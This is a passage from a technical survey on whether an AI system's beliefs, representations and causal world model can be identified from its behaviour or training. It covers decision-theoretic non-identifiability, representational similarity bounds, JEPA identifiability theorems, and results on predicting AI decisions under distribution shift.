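Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair isn't enough. A computer program for any of these three pairs needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. No pair can be much simpler than that, because every pair yields the policy. A pair that separates the robot's real goals from its real mistakes has to contain more information, so it will probably be more complex. In this framework, a false belief is one possible source of bad planning, so an observer who can't separate goals from errors can't isolate beliefs either.

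### Ways of narrowing the interpretations

A tester who knows what the agent wants can work out the probabilities from the products. The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues takes the agent's goals as given, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer sees the utility values. This assumption is reasonable for a system built to maximise a stated score. It is less secure for a system that has learned to follow instructions, because the tester knows the instruction but has to assume that the system has adopted it as its goal.

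The observer could also offer choices that separate value from belief. In 1983 the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using preferences under hypothetical probabilities. The observer could tell both weather bettors to suppose that rain has a 50 per cent chance. The first would still be indifferent between the bets, but the second would prefer to bet on rain, because the prize is worth three times as much to it in the rain. The method works only if the agent really adopts the hypothetical probability.

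Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that richer choices will solve the problem in general. Savage's theory requires acts that have the same consequence in every state, but it's hard to see what act could have the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory gives a unique probability by adding preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". One can choose a meal of chicken and white wine, but no choice of meal reveals a preference between the two conditionals. James Joyce's extension adds the agent's comparative confidence, which an observer can't get from preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that constraints weak enough for ordinary agents to satisfy don't settle what those agents believe, while stronger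 theories either exclude ordinary agents or need information that behaviour doesn't supply.

Lewis's Principle of Charity is a third way to break the tie. If the weather records the second bettor has seen suggest a 50 per cent chance of rain, charity favours a belief of 0.5 over one of 0.25. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter would first need to know what Karla took her evidence to be and what she thought likely before she had it. Engineers may have a complete record of a robot's sensor readings, which removes part of this difficulty, but they still don't know how the robot generalises from them. In safety testing, a tester who prefers to attribute sensible beliefs to a system will also tend to overlook a false belief, such as the pizza drone's belief about its delivery address, whenever an odd goal would explain the behaviour equally well.

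Simplicity can still help if the observer combines it with these other assumptions. It favours the first weather bettor, whose prize has one value instead of two. But in the currency example, a value that is constant in dollars varies in yen, and neither description is obviously simpler. The observer has to decide what counts as the same prize before using simplicity to choose between probabilities.

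### Assigning a world model to a coin toss

One might object that if interpretation is this flexible, even a purely random policy has a world model. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin at every junction to decide between left and right. An observer could say that the robot is indifferent to where it goes, which makes every turn optimal whatever map of the building it has, even if it has none. Or, given a log of 100 turns, the observer could claim that the robot wanted a parcel and believed before each turn that the parcel lay in the direction it then took, which would make all 100 turns rational.

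The objection succeeds against the view that a consistent interpretation is enough for a world model. Savage excludes total indifference by requiring that the agent prefer at least one act to another, but this does not exclude the second interpretation, which gives the robot a goal and changes its beliefs at every junction. Dennett's standard rules out both. The second interpretation, which is based on the log, needs 100 separate beliefs to account for 100 coin tosses, and it will predict the next turn correctly only half the time. Indifference predicts equal chances of left and right, but so does the statement that the robot tosses a coin, so the beliefs add nothing, as with the lectern.

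This defence makes having a world model a matter of degree, because it depends on how much an interpretation improves prediction. Dennett accepts this and says there is "no magic moment" between a thermostat and a system that really represents its surroundings. A tester who has to issue a yes-or-no certificate would need to choose a cut-off, and Dennett's account doesn't supply one.

### Whether inner beliefs need behavioural criteria

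Looking for beliefs in a language model's activations may not avoid these problems. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, but that we have perfect access to the models' internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that this access isn't enough to identify which inner states are beliefs.

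Friedman and Duede examine four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for an inner representation to count as a belief. The representation should usually be accurate, cohere with the system's other representations, work in the same way across different subjects, and guide what the system does. The last condition already refers to behaviour. Friedman and Duede argue that meeting all four would still not distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A lawyer who privately thinks a client is guilty may accept the client's innocence for the length of a trial, and reason and act on it throughout. A probe, a small predictor trained to read a quantity from activations, could find the same "true" signal whether a system believed a claim or only accepted it. We can tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance tends to vary with what is at stake,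 while belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence.

Friedman and Duede therefore propose that researchers study a model's behaviour while varying its training or standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They still expect findings about mechanisms to be useful, once behaviour has shown researchers what to look for. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that such findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states.

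This is a strong argument about evidence, but it doesn't establish that belief consists in behaviour. One of Friedman and Duede's own neuroscience examples illustrates the difference. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and for a time researchers studied them by applying signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, researchers learned that those signals resembled communication from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. They needed to observe the fish's behaviour to find the mechanism, but the mechanism existed before anyone watched the fish hunt.

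## Whether nearly perfect prediction fixes the representation

By the theorem, softmax predictors with equal outputs have embeddings that are equal up to an invertible matrix. But separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, and a tester can measure outputs only to limited precision. The theorem therefore helps in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply embeddings that nearly match in this sense. Whether they do depends on how one measures "nearly equal".

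The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an input x, the divergence of a second model's probabilities p′ from a first model's probabilities p is

D(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. One then averages over inputs. The divergence is zero only if the models agree exactly, and each output counts in proportion to its probability under the first model. It is also what ordinary training reduces: a language model's expected loss is the KL divergence of its predictions from the true distribution of text, plus a constant.

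### Rearranging the embeddings

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. In a small example of the construction, two image classifiers have two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. Each label's unembedding is a vector of length ℓ, and each image's embedding is a vector of length 1 in the same direction as its label's unembedding.

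| Direction | Label in the first model | Label in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| East | car | car |
| North | truck | ship |
| West | ship | truck |
| South | bird | bird |

The second model is the first with the unembeddings of "truck" and "ship" swapped and the embeddings of truck and ship images moved with them. Both models classify every image correctly. But car and ship images have opposite embeddings in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite. In the second model they are at right angles, so no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's.

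The last step lengthens the unembeddings. For a truck image, "truck" scores ℓ, the two neighbouring labels score 0 and the opposite label scores −ℓ. "Car" is a neighbour of "truck" in the first model and its opposite in the second.

| ℓ | Probability of "truck" in both | "Car" in the first | "Car" in the second | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0.015 |
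| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.000006 | 0.00000000004 | 0.00007 |

The divergence is the same for the other three kinds of image. It shrinks towards zero because both models become almost certain of the right label, while the embeddings do not change. In the paper's simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of embeddings, never rose above 0.001.

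This is consistent with the exact theorem, because the outputs are never quite equal. The log-odds of "car" against "truck" are −ℓ in the first model and −2ℓ in the second, so the gap grows with ℓ. A tester who could read the exact probabilities would notice the difference, but one who could only sample labels would need a great many samples. At ℓ = 12, the first model labels a truck image "car" about once in 163,000 tries, and the second practically never does.

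If every input in a dataset has one correct label, the same construction gives two models whose losses are as close to zero as one likes, so even an almost perfect score doesn't determine the embeddings. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that language models encode concepts such as topic linearly. They assume that a model's predictions converge to the true distribution, and coming close to it in KL divergence may not be enough to support their conclusion.

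### Ten classifiers with the same task

To see whether such rearrangements occur in training, the researchers trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed between runs. Each network had a two-dimensional embedding in which the images of each class formed a cluster. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten networks, and so were "cat" and "dog". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five, and in four of the other five "frog" lay between them. The researchers suggest that separating classes that look alike would hurt performance, while other classes can go in several equally good places.

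Two of the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in the other between "automobile" and "horse". The experiment shows that models with nearly equal loss can have different embeddings. It doesn't show this for trained models with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between these two networks' outputs was about 1.13, far from zero.

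### Distances that count unlikely outputs

The KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it multiplies the disagreement over each output by that output's probability. At ℓ = 12, the models' probabilities for "car" differ by a factor of 163,000, but this disagreement has a weight of only six in a million. The embeddings depend on the log-odds, where the disagreement is not scaled down by the output's probability.

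The same paper introduces a distance based on log-probabilities, the log-likelihood variance distance. In outline, one computes it as follows:

1. For each label, take the log-probabilities that each model gives it across the inputs, and divide them by the standard deviation of that label's log-odds in the same model.
2. Subtract one model's scaled values from the other's, and measure how much the difference varies from input to input. A constant difference doesn't count, because it only shifts the embeddings.
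3. Do the same with inputs and labels exchanged, and take the largest result.

Two more terms, with a very small weight, ensure that the distance is zero only when the outputs are identical. In the simulation, this distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

If the distance between two models is at most ε, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which gives a bound of 6.2, too large to guarantee any similarity between their representations.

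Larger networks may be more alike, even though nothing guarantees it. The researchers trained small networks to label points in a plane by their angle, with 20 runs at each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. The distances between wider networks were smaller on average and varied less, and their representations were more similar. This is encouraging, but the task was very simple.

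Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits (the scores that enter the softmax, shifted to average zero for each input). They prove that a small logit distance makes the embeddings nearly linearly related, and that a concept one can read linearly from one model is then approximately readable from the other. They also calculate how much the KL divergence can guarantee. If both models always give every output a probability of at least τ, then

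(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of one millionth would allow a squared logit distance of 23.

Their distillation experiments show that a student network trained to imitate a teacher's outputs can lose information held in the teacher's embeddings. The teacher sorted bird images into 33 classes, and its embeddings also encoded an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence named the class correctly 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. Yet a linear classifier could read the attribute from their embeddings only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 3 per cent by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the classifier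 succeeded 72 to 75 per cent of the time.

The logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely outputs. It does show that a tester who checked only the class labels would have had no reason to suspect a difference in what the embeddings encoded. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models. They cite studies that find linear similarity between models trained in the ordinary way, and they suggest that the early phase of training may produce it. If so, the similarity depends on how the models learned, not only on their outputs.

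There is also a case for ignoring unlikely outputs, since a model's tiny probabilities may be mostly noise, which a student model trained to match them may copy.

### Training tasks that force a correct representation

Two models with matching embeddings could both misrepresent the world. Several theorems from 2026 about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) address correctness by examining whether a training task has any optimal solution other than the true state. A JEPA encodes each observation, such as a video frame, as a list of numbers and learns to predict the encoding of a related observation, such as the next frame, instead of its pixels. It could succeed trivially by giving every frame the same encoding. LeJEPA, a version by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, prevents this by pushing the encodings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same bell-shaped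 spread in every direction.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume a world with N independent hidden variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. From one moment to the next, each variable z changes to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown nonlinear process, such as a camera, turns the variables into observations. The encoder has to keep consecutive encodings as close together as possible while their overall distribution stays Gaussian. The theorem states that the best encoders recover the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, and that no other encoder does as well.

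The proof compares how well different features persist over time. If a variable's correlation with its next value is ρ = 0.9, the correlation for its square is only 0.81. In general, a component of degree d has correlation ρᵈ. Any nonlinear distortion adds components that persist less, which raises the loss, so the best encoder must be linear. The Gaussian requirement then makes it a rotation or reflection.

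In this setting, nearly perfect training does imply a nearly correct representation. Suppose the loss is δ above its minimum and the covariance matrix of the encodings differs from the ideal by ε. Some rotation or reflection of the true state then matches the encodings with a mean squared error of at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.05 and the error is at most 0.06, while each true variable has a variance of 1. A small KL divergence did not guarantee a small error, because rearranged embeddings could be almost as good as the originals. Here the assumptions about the world ensure that every distortion makes prediction worse.

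Those assumptions are restrictive. Klindt and colleagues prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best encoders are always linear, among worlds where the variables are independent, the noise is additive and the distribution stays the same over time. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered over 99.9 per cent of the variance of up to 2,048 hidden variables.

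They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95 per cent of the variance in the encodings. When the images came from the arm's movements under a trained controller, a linear function never explained more than half of the variance, although a linear readout could still recover each angle moderately well. The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases. The controller's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

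### What a rotation can hide

Recovery up to rotation is enough for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose costs depend only on distances will choose the same actions in the rotated space as in the true one.

Nearly perfect prediction is not enough to establish what each variable stands for. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. After a 45-degree rotation of the representation, one learned variable is the sum of the cup's and the knife's positions and another is their difference, each divided by √2. Changing either variable alone changes the represented position of both objects. No test of the encodings' distribution can detect this, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by any rotation.

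Zheng and colleagues remove the ambiguity with another assumption about the world, that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The cup's position and the knife's position affect different pixels, while each mixed variable affects both sets. If the effects do not happen to cancel, the rotation with the fewest dependencies between learned variables and observations recovers the true variables, except for their order and signs.

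### The effects of actions

LeJEPA's theorem describes a world that changes on its own. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* adds actions, so that the state changes according to

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. A network learns an encoder and also a predictor that takes the current encoding and an action. The data come from a behaviour policy, which is whatever rule chose the actions during recording. The paper gives two conditions that together ensure that the best encoder recovers the state up to rotation or reflection, and that the best predictor gives the right average outcome for every action.

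The first condition concerns Az + Ba, the part of the next state that one can predict. Each direction of the state has a total variance of 1, and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of Az + Ba give the predictable share of it along the main axes. The condition is that

smallest eigenvalue − (largest eigenvalue)² > 0.

The condition holds for eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.5, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, but fails for 0.9 and 0.5, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. The largest eigenvalue is squared because a nonlinear feature, such as the square of the most predictable variable, can have a predictable share that high. In the failing case such a feature could reach 0.81, above the 0.5 of a state variable, so the proof cannot rule out an encoder that stores the feature in place of the variable. If all directions are equally predictable, the condition always holds, because a number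 between 0 and 1 is larger than its square.

A negative margin removes the guarantee but doesn't mean learning will fail. In the paper's experiments, the errors changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero. A small positive margin gives only a weak guarantee when training is imperfect, because the bound on the error is proportional to the excess loss divided by the margin.

The second condition is that the actions still vary in every direction once the state is known. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state violates this condition. Suppose a trolley's next speed is 0.9 times its current speed minus 0.4 times the braking force, and its controller always brakes with a force equal to half the current speed. Random disturbances aside, the recorded speed falls to 0.7 of its previous value at each step. A model in which the trolley slows to 0.7 by itself and the brake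 does nothing fits these records equally well, however many are collected from the same controller. If the controller stopped braking, the true speed would fall only to 0.9 of its previous value, but the model would still predict 0.7.

A little randomness in the actions makes their effects identifiable in principle, but the estimates may still be poor. If the actions have a total standard deviation of 1 and their random part has a standard deviation of σ, a predictor's error can be 1/σ² times as large on freely varied actions as on recorded ones, or 100 times as large when σ = 0.1. In the experiments, predictors trained on a deterministic policy were accurate for that policy's own actions but badly wrong for others. Planners that used these predictors missed their goals, but the planning error almost disappeared when the recorded actions varied enough.

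Varied actions can also replace the Gaussian assumption. For d hidden variables, *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) requires 2d + 1 actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, so the two-joint arm needs at least five. If the observations also preserve the full state, the best encoder recovers each variable separately, up to their order and a reversible rescaling of each. This is a stronger result than recovery up to rotation, because the different actions separate variables that a fixed transition rule would leave mixed.

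Recordings of skilled behaviour are poor evidence because they contain little of the needed variation. An expert controller tends to do the same thing in the same situation and to stay in a small part of the state space, as the trained arm controller did.

### Using such a theorem as a certificate

The JEPA theorems derive a system's representation from its training data and objective, not from answers to a tester's questions. An auditor who wanted to rely on one would therefore need training records, and would have to establish several facts:

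| Requirement | Evidence available to the auditor |
|---|---|
| The system was trained on the theorem's objective | The training code |
| The encodings have a standard Gaussian distribution | A large sample of encodings |
| The loss is close to its minimum | The final loss, but the minimum depends on how predictable the hidden state is |
| The encoder has one output for each hidden variable | The spread of the encodings, which revealed the right number in simulations by Klindt and colleagues |
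| The observations determine the state | Knowledge of the sensors |
| The hidden variables have the assumed distribution | Prior knowledge of the environment |
| Actions vary in every relevant state | The rule that chose the actions, or logs that record the state as well |

The assumption about the hidden variables is the hardest to support. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't reveal whether real hidden variables are Gaussian, but argue that quantities that combine many small influences often will be. An earlier theorem covers networks that learn by comparing altered copies of the same input, and Nelson and colleagues similarly note that nobody can validate one of its conditions without access to the true hidden factors. An auditor has that access in a simulator, but could then compare the encodings with the true state directly and would hardly need the theorem.

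These certificates don't apply to a language model trained to predict the next token, because it has a different objective. Even where a certificate applies, it covers only the state representation and, for controlled systems, the transition model. An auditor would still have to check whether the system uses them when it chooses an action.

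## Whether behaviour in tested conditions fixes beliefs about untested ones

Because the braking trolley's controller always braked in the same way, the trolley's records fitted two models, one in which the brake works and one in which it does nothing. Similarly, an observer may not know what an AI system expects after a shift, a change in the environment's mechanisms. This can happen even if the system has tried every action and learned its effects perfectly, and its beliefs are right wherever anyone has checked them.

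### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model describes an environment as a set of variables. Each variable has a function that computes it from some of the others and from hidden random factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions, for example with a constant, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability that there is a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not.

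Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI acts as if it had such a model and chose the best decision according to that model. They make no claim about its cognitive architecture. The AI is "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there. The observer sees the same probabilities, which requires records of every decision, including those the AI would normally reject. An AI that explores before settling on a policy would supply these records.

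### A medical system with two possible models

In their main example, a grounded AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Someone now proposes to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The AI might hold either of two models:

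| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Treatments that help without the drug (both models) | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| Share helped by treatment 0 | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
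| Share helped by treatment 1 | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models give the same predictions for every patient, so they imply the same records, and treatment 1 is better in both. With the drug, treatment 1 is still better in the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but treatment 0 is better in the second, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5. Without the drug, these patients' blood pressure would be 0, so no record shows how they respond when it is 1.

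If the world follows the first model and the AI holds the second, the AI will give treatment 0 to patients on the drug and help 20 per cent of them, when it could have helped 80 per cent. Nothing in its earlier record would have distinguished it from an AI with the correct model.

### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better in every model that fits the records. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When the AI chooses between two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent, but with ten, an observer might exclude a dangerous one without knowing which of the other nine the AI will choose.

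Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variables at known values. In the simplest case, the AI sees nothing about the patient before it decides. The records show what each treatment does for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is 1 even without the drug. With the drug, a treatment might help all of the other 60 per cent or none of them. The patients in the known group who are helped by treatment 1 make up 0.4 of all patients, so with the drug it could help anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 of all patients. For treatment 0, the known share is 0.2, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The AI could believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by as much as 0.4, as in the second model, or that treatment 0 is worse than treatment 1 by as much as 0.8. The observer therefore cannot rule out either treatment.

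In this simple case, an observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

P₁(benefit, Z = 1) + P₀(no benefit, Z = 1) > 1,

where Z is blood pressure and the subscript shows which treatment the patients received. The left side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which falls short by 0.4. The condition for ruling out treatment 1 is the same with the treatments exchanged, and there the sum is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, which falls short by 0.8. When both sums are below 1, as here, one can construct two models that fit the records and favour opposite treatments.

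Suppose a share p of patients have blood pressure 1 without the drug, whichever treatment they get. For the AI to be predictable, the better treatment must help more of those patients than the other does, by a margin above (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.9 that margin is 11 percentage points. For p = 0.4 it is 150 points, which is more than the possible maximum of 100, so no results from the original patients could have made this AI predictable. An observer can only make such predictions about conditions that were already common in the records.

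### Adding assumptions and environments

The result relies on strong assumptions about the AI. Bellot and colleagues calculate what happens when some of these assumptions hold only approximately. A positive number in this table would let the observer rule out a treatment.

| What the observer can assume about the AI | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
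|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| It is grounded and maximises the recorded benefit | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It is grounded but pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90 per cent of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the AI also overlooks small differences in benefit, the advantage must exceed some threshold above zero before the observer can rule anything out.

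Other information narrows the range. Suppose that new patients will all have blood pressure 1 and a low-salt diet, and that 70 per cent of the original patients keep to this diet, whatever their blood pressure. Then only 28 per cent of the original patients meet both conditions. If the AI is also grounded in a ward where everyone takes the blood pressure drug, 70 per cent of the patients in that ward meet both conditions. The margin that one treatment needs among the matching patients then falls from 257 percentage points, which is impossible, to 43. The second theorem covers any number of such environments and shows how to combine them to get the tightest possible bounds.

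An assumption about causes can help even more. If patients whose readings the drug has raised respond just like patients with naturally high readings, the success rates among patients with naturally high readings apply to everyone on the drug. Those rates are 50 per cent for treatment 0 and 100 per cent for treatment 1, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, in which the two kinds of patient respond alike only within groups that share some further characteristic. This also tightens the bounds. But the assumption has to hold in the AI's model, not only in the world. They suggest telling the AI about the assumption, though the old records don't reveal whether the AI has accepted it.

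Vague information about a shift does little to narrow down what the AI will decide. If the AI learns only that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Bellot and colleagues also consider a move to older patients, 90 per cent of whom have blood pressure 1 for unknown reasons. For patients with that reading, the guaranteed limits are −0.55 and −1, so the AI could still choose either treatment.

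### The system's view of fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an AI considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, under which a decision is fair to a person if that person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, such as another sex or race. The fairness gap is the average difference, according to the AI's model, between people's outcomes and those they would have had as members of the other group.

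Behaviour leaves this gap as uncertain as it could be. If a decision gives members of one group an average benefit of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI may believe that their average would have been anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average benefit, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so no record of behaviour can show that the AI regards a decision as unfair, or as nearly fair. A tester could change the group named in a patient's file and see whether the AI's decision changes, but that would test the AI's decision rule, not its belief about how the patient would have fared in the other group.

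Perceived harm is less uncertain, although the paper's introduction says that behaviour alone can reveal neither. The paper defines a decision as harming a person if they would have been better off under a default decision. The harm of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 is the share of patients whom only treatment 0 would help. In both medical models, without the drug, these are the type 3 patients, who make up 0.2 of the total. The overall success rates, 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1, are consistent with any share from 0 to 0.4. If the observer separates patients by blood pressure, and knows that the treatments don't affect it, the upper limit falls to 0.2, because treatment 1 helps everyone whose blood pressure is 1.

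Sometimes the records even show that a grounded AI must believe its decision does harm. If the default helps 90 per cent of patients and the AI's choice helps 50 per cent, at least 40 per cent of patients would have been better off with the default.

### Agents that adapt to every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

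- The agent makes one decision to maximise a utility that the tester knows, and the decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment on which the utility depends.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The tester knows the relevant variables, including every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The shifts include every local intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value or changes its values by a fixed rule, and every random mixture of such interventions. They also include hiding some of the agent's inputs.
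- The agent knows which shift has occurred and performs close to the best possible policy without retraining.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment with known effects on some diseases. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so to make good decisions, the doctor must know how the diseases and their symptoms affect one another. An agent that had to detect the shift for itself would need to know at least as much.

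For almost all environments of this kind, the policies of a perfectly adapting agent determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best utility, the tester may miss weak causal links, and the errors in the estimated probabilities are at most proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, the causal model is enough to work out the best policy for each shift.

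"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For instance, a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average might never affect the decisions of an agent that maximises the average. Such cases have zero probability if the parameters are drawn at random, but engineers may deliberately build exact balances into a system.

### Finding a cause from a change of choice

In this proof, as in the extraction of transition probabilities from goals, the tester looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches. The following example takes its numbers from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). A delivery robot must wait at one of two lifts, and scores a point if it picks the one that comes. The left lift comes with probability 0.7 when the loading bay is closed and 0.1 when the bay is open. The tester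 doesn't know these probabilities.

1. Tell the robot that someone has closed the loading bay. It waits on the left.
2. Tell it instead that an engineer has set the controls to send the right lift. It waits on the right.
3. Describe a mixture, in which the first intervention happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise. Waiting on the left now succeeds with probability 0.7q, and waiting on the right with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so an optimal robot switches there.
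4. Calculate the hidden probability as 1/(2q), which gives 0.7.
5. Repeat the process with the bay open, mixing in an intervention that sends the left lift. The robot switches at q = 5/9, so the right lift comes with probability 0.9.

Opening the bay changes which lift is likely to come, so the bay's state is a cause of which lift arrives. If staff just tended to open the bay after the right lift had come, the two would be correlated, but opening the bay by hand would not affect the lifts. The tester can then work out how often the bay is closed. If the robot's choices imply that the left lift comes 40 per cent of the time overall, the bay must be closed half the time, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The general proof uses the same method, working backwards from the utility through the causes of each variable.

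A robot allowed to score up to 0.05 points below the best score can switch anywhere between about q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The tester's estimate would then lie between 0.67 and 0.74.

This procedure is consistent with the medical example because the two papers assume different evidence. Bellot and colleagues' observer sees decisions and outcomes in the original environment, while Richens and Everitt's tester also sees what the agent would do after every described intervention. The medical AI with the wrong model fails Richens and Everitt's condition because it would choose badly for patients on the drug. If the tester assumes only that an AI always makes the choice its own model favours, the same calculation recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The tester could distinguish the two medical models just by asking what the AI would prescribe to patients on the drug.

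The theorem requires good performance after every local intervention, so it leaves few untested local interventions to make predictions about. But the recovered model also determines the best response to more complex changes, such as making a variable depend on a new cause, and to different goals that involve the same variables.

### Changed goals and changed environments

Success at many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than success across changed environments. Richens and colleagues show this with two variables that change in the same time step. Suppose that whenever a robot opens a storeroom door, a warning light and an alarm either both come on or both stay off, with equal probability. The light may trigger the alarm, or the reverse. The transition probabilities are the same either way, so the robot doesn't need to know which triggers which. It can use those probabilities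 alone to plan for any goal, such as getting through without setting off the alarm.

Now an engineer sets the light to stay on permanently and tells the robot. If the light triggers the alarm, the alarm will sound every time and the robot should take another route. If the alarm triggers the light, the alarm will still sound only half the time. A robot that adapts correctly must know which causes which, but one that has only pursued new goals in the unchanged building might not know this. However, a robot with a causal model of the variables can plan for any goal that concerns them.

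Richens and Everitt consider a system that learns to predict labels from features, using only records of the two together. These records generally can't show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, so without further assumptions the system can't learn to adapt to every change in either. But unlabelled examples from the changed environments can reveal the direction. Their theorem therefore implies that a system without a causal model will adapt badly to some shift, but not that ordinary training will produce such a model.

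### Extensions and remaining limits

Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to hold also for agents whose decisions change the environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. In one of their examples, an AI controls a garden sprinkler, so its decision affects whether the grass gets wet. They also find conditions under which one adaptable agent provides enough information about an environment to work out the best policies for other agents there. In the earlier workshop version, however, the tester must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities, which are some of the facts that someone studying an unfamiliar agent would most want to learn.

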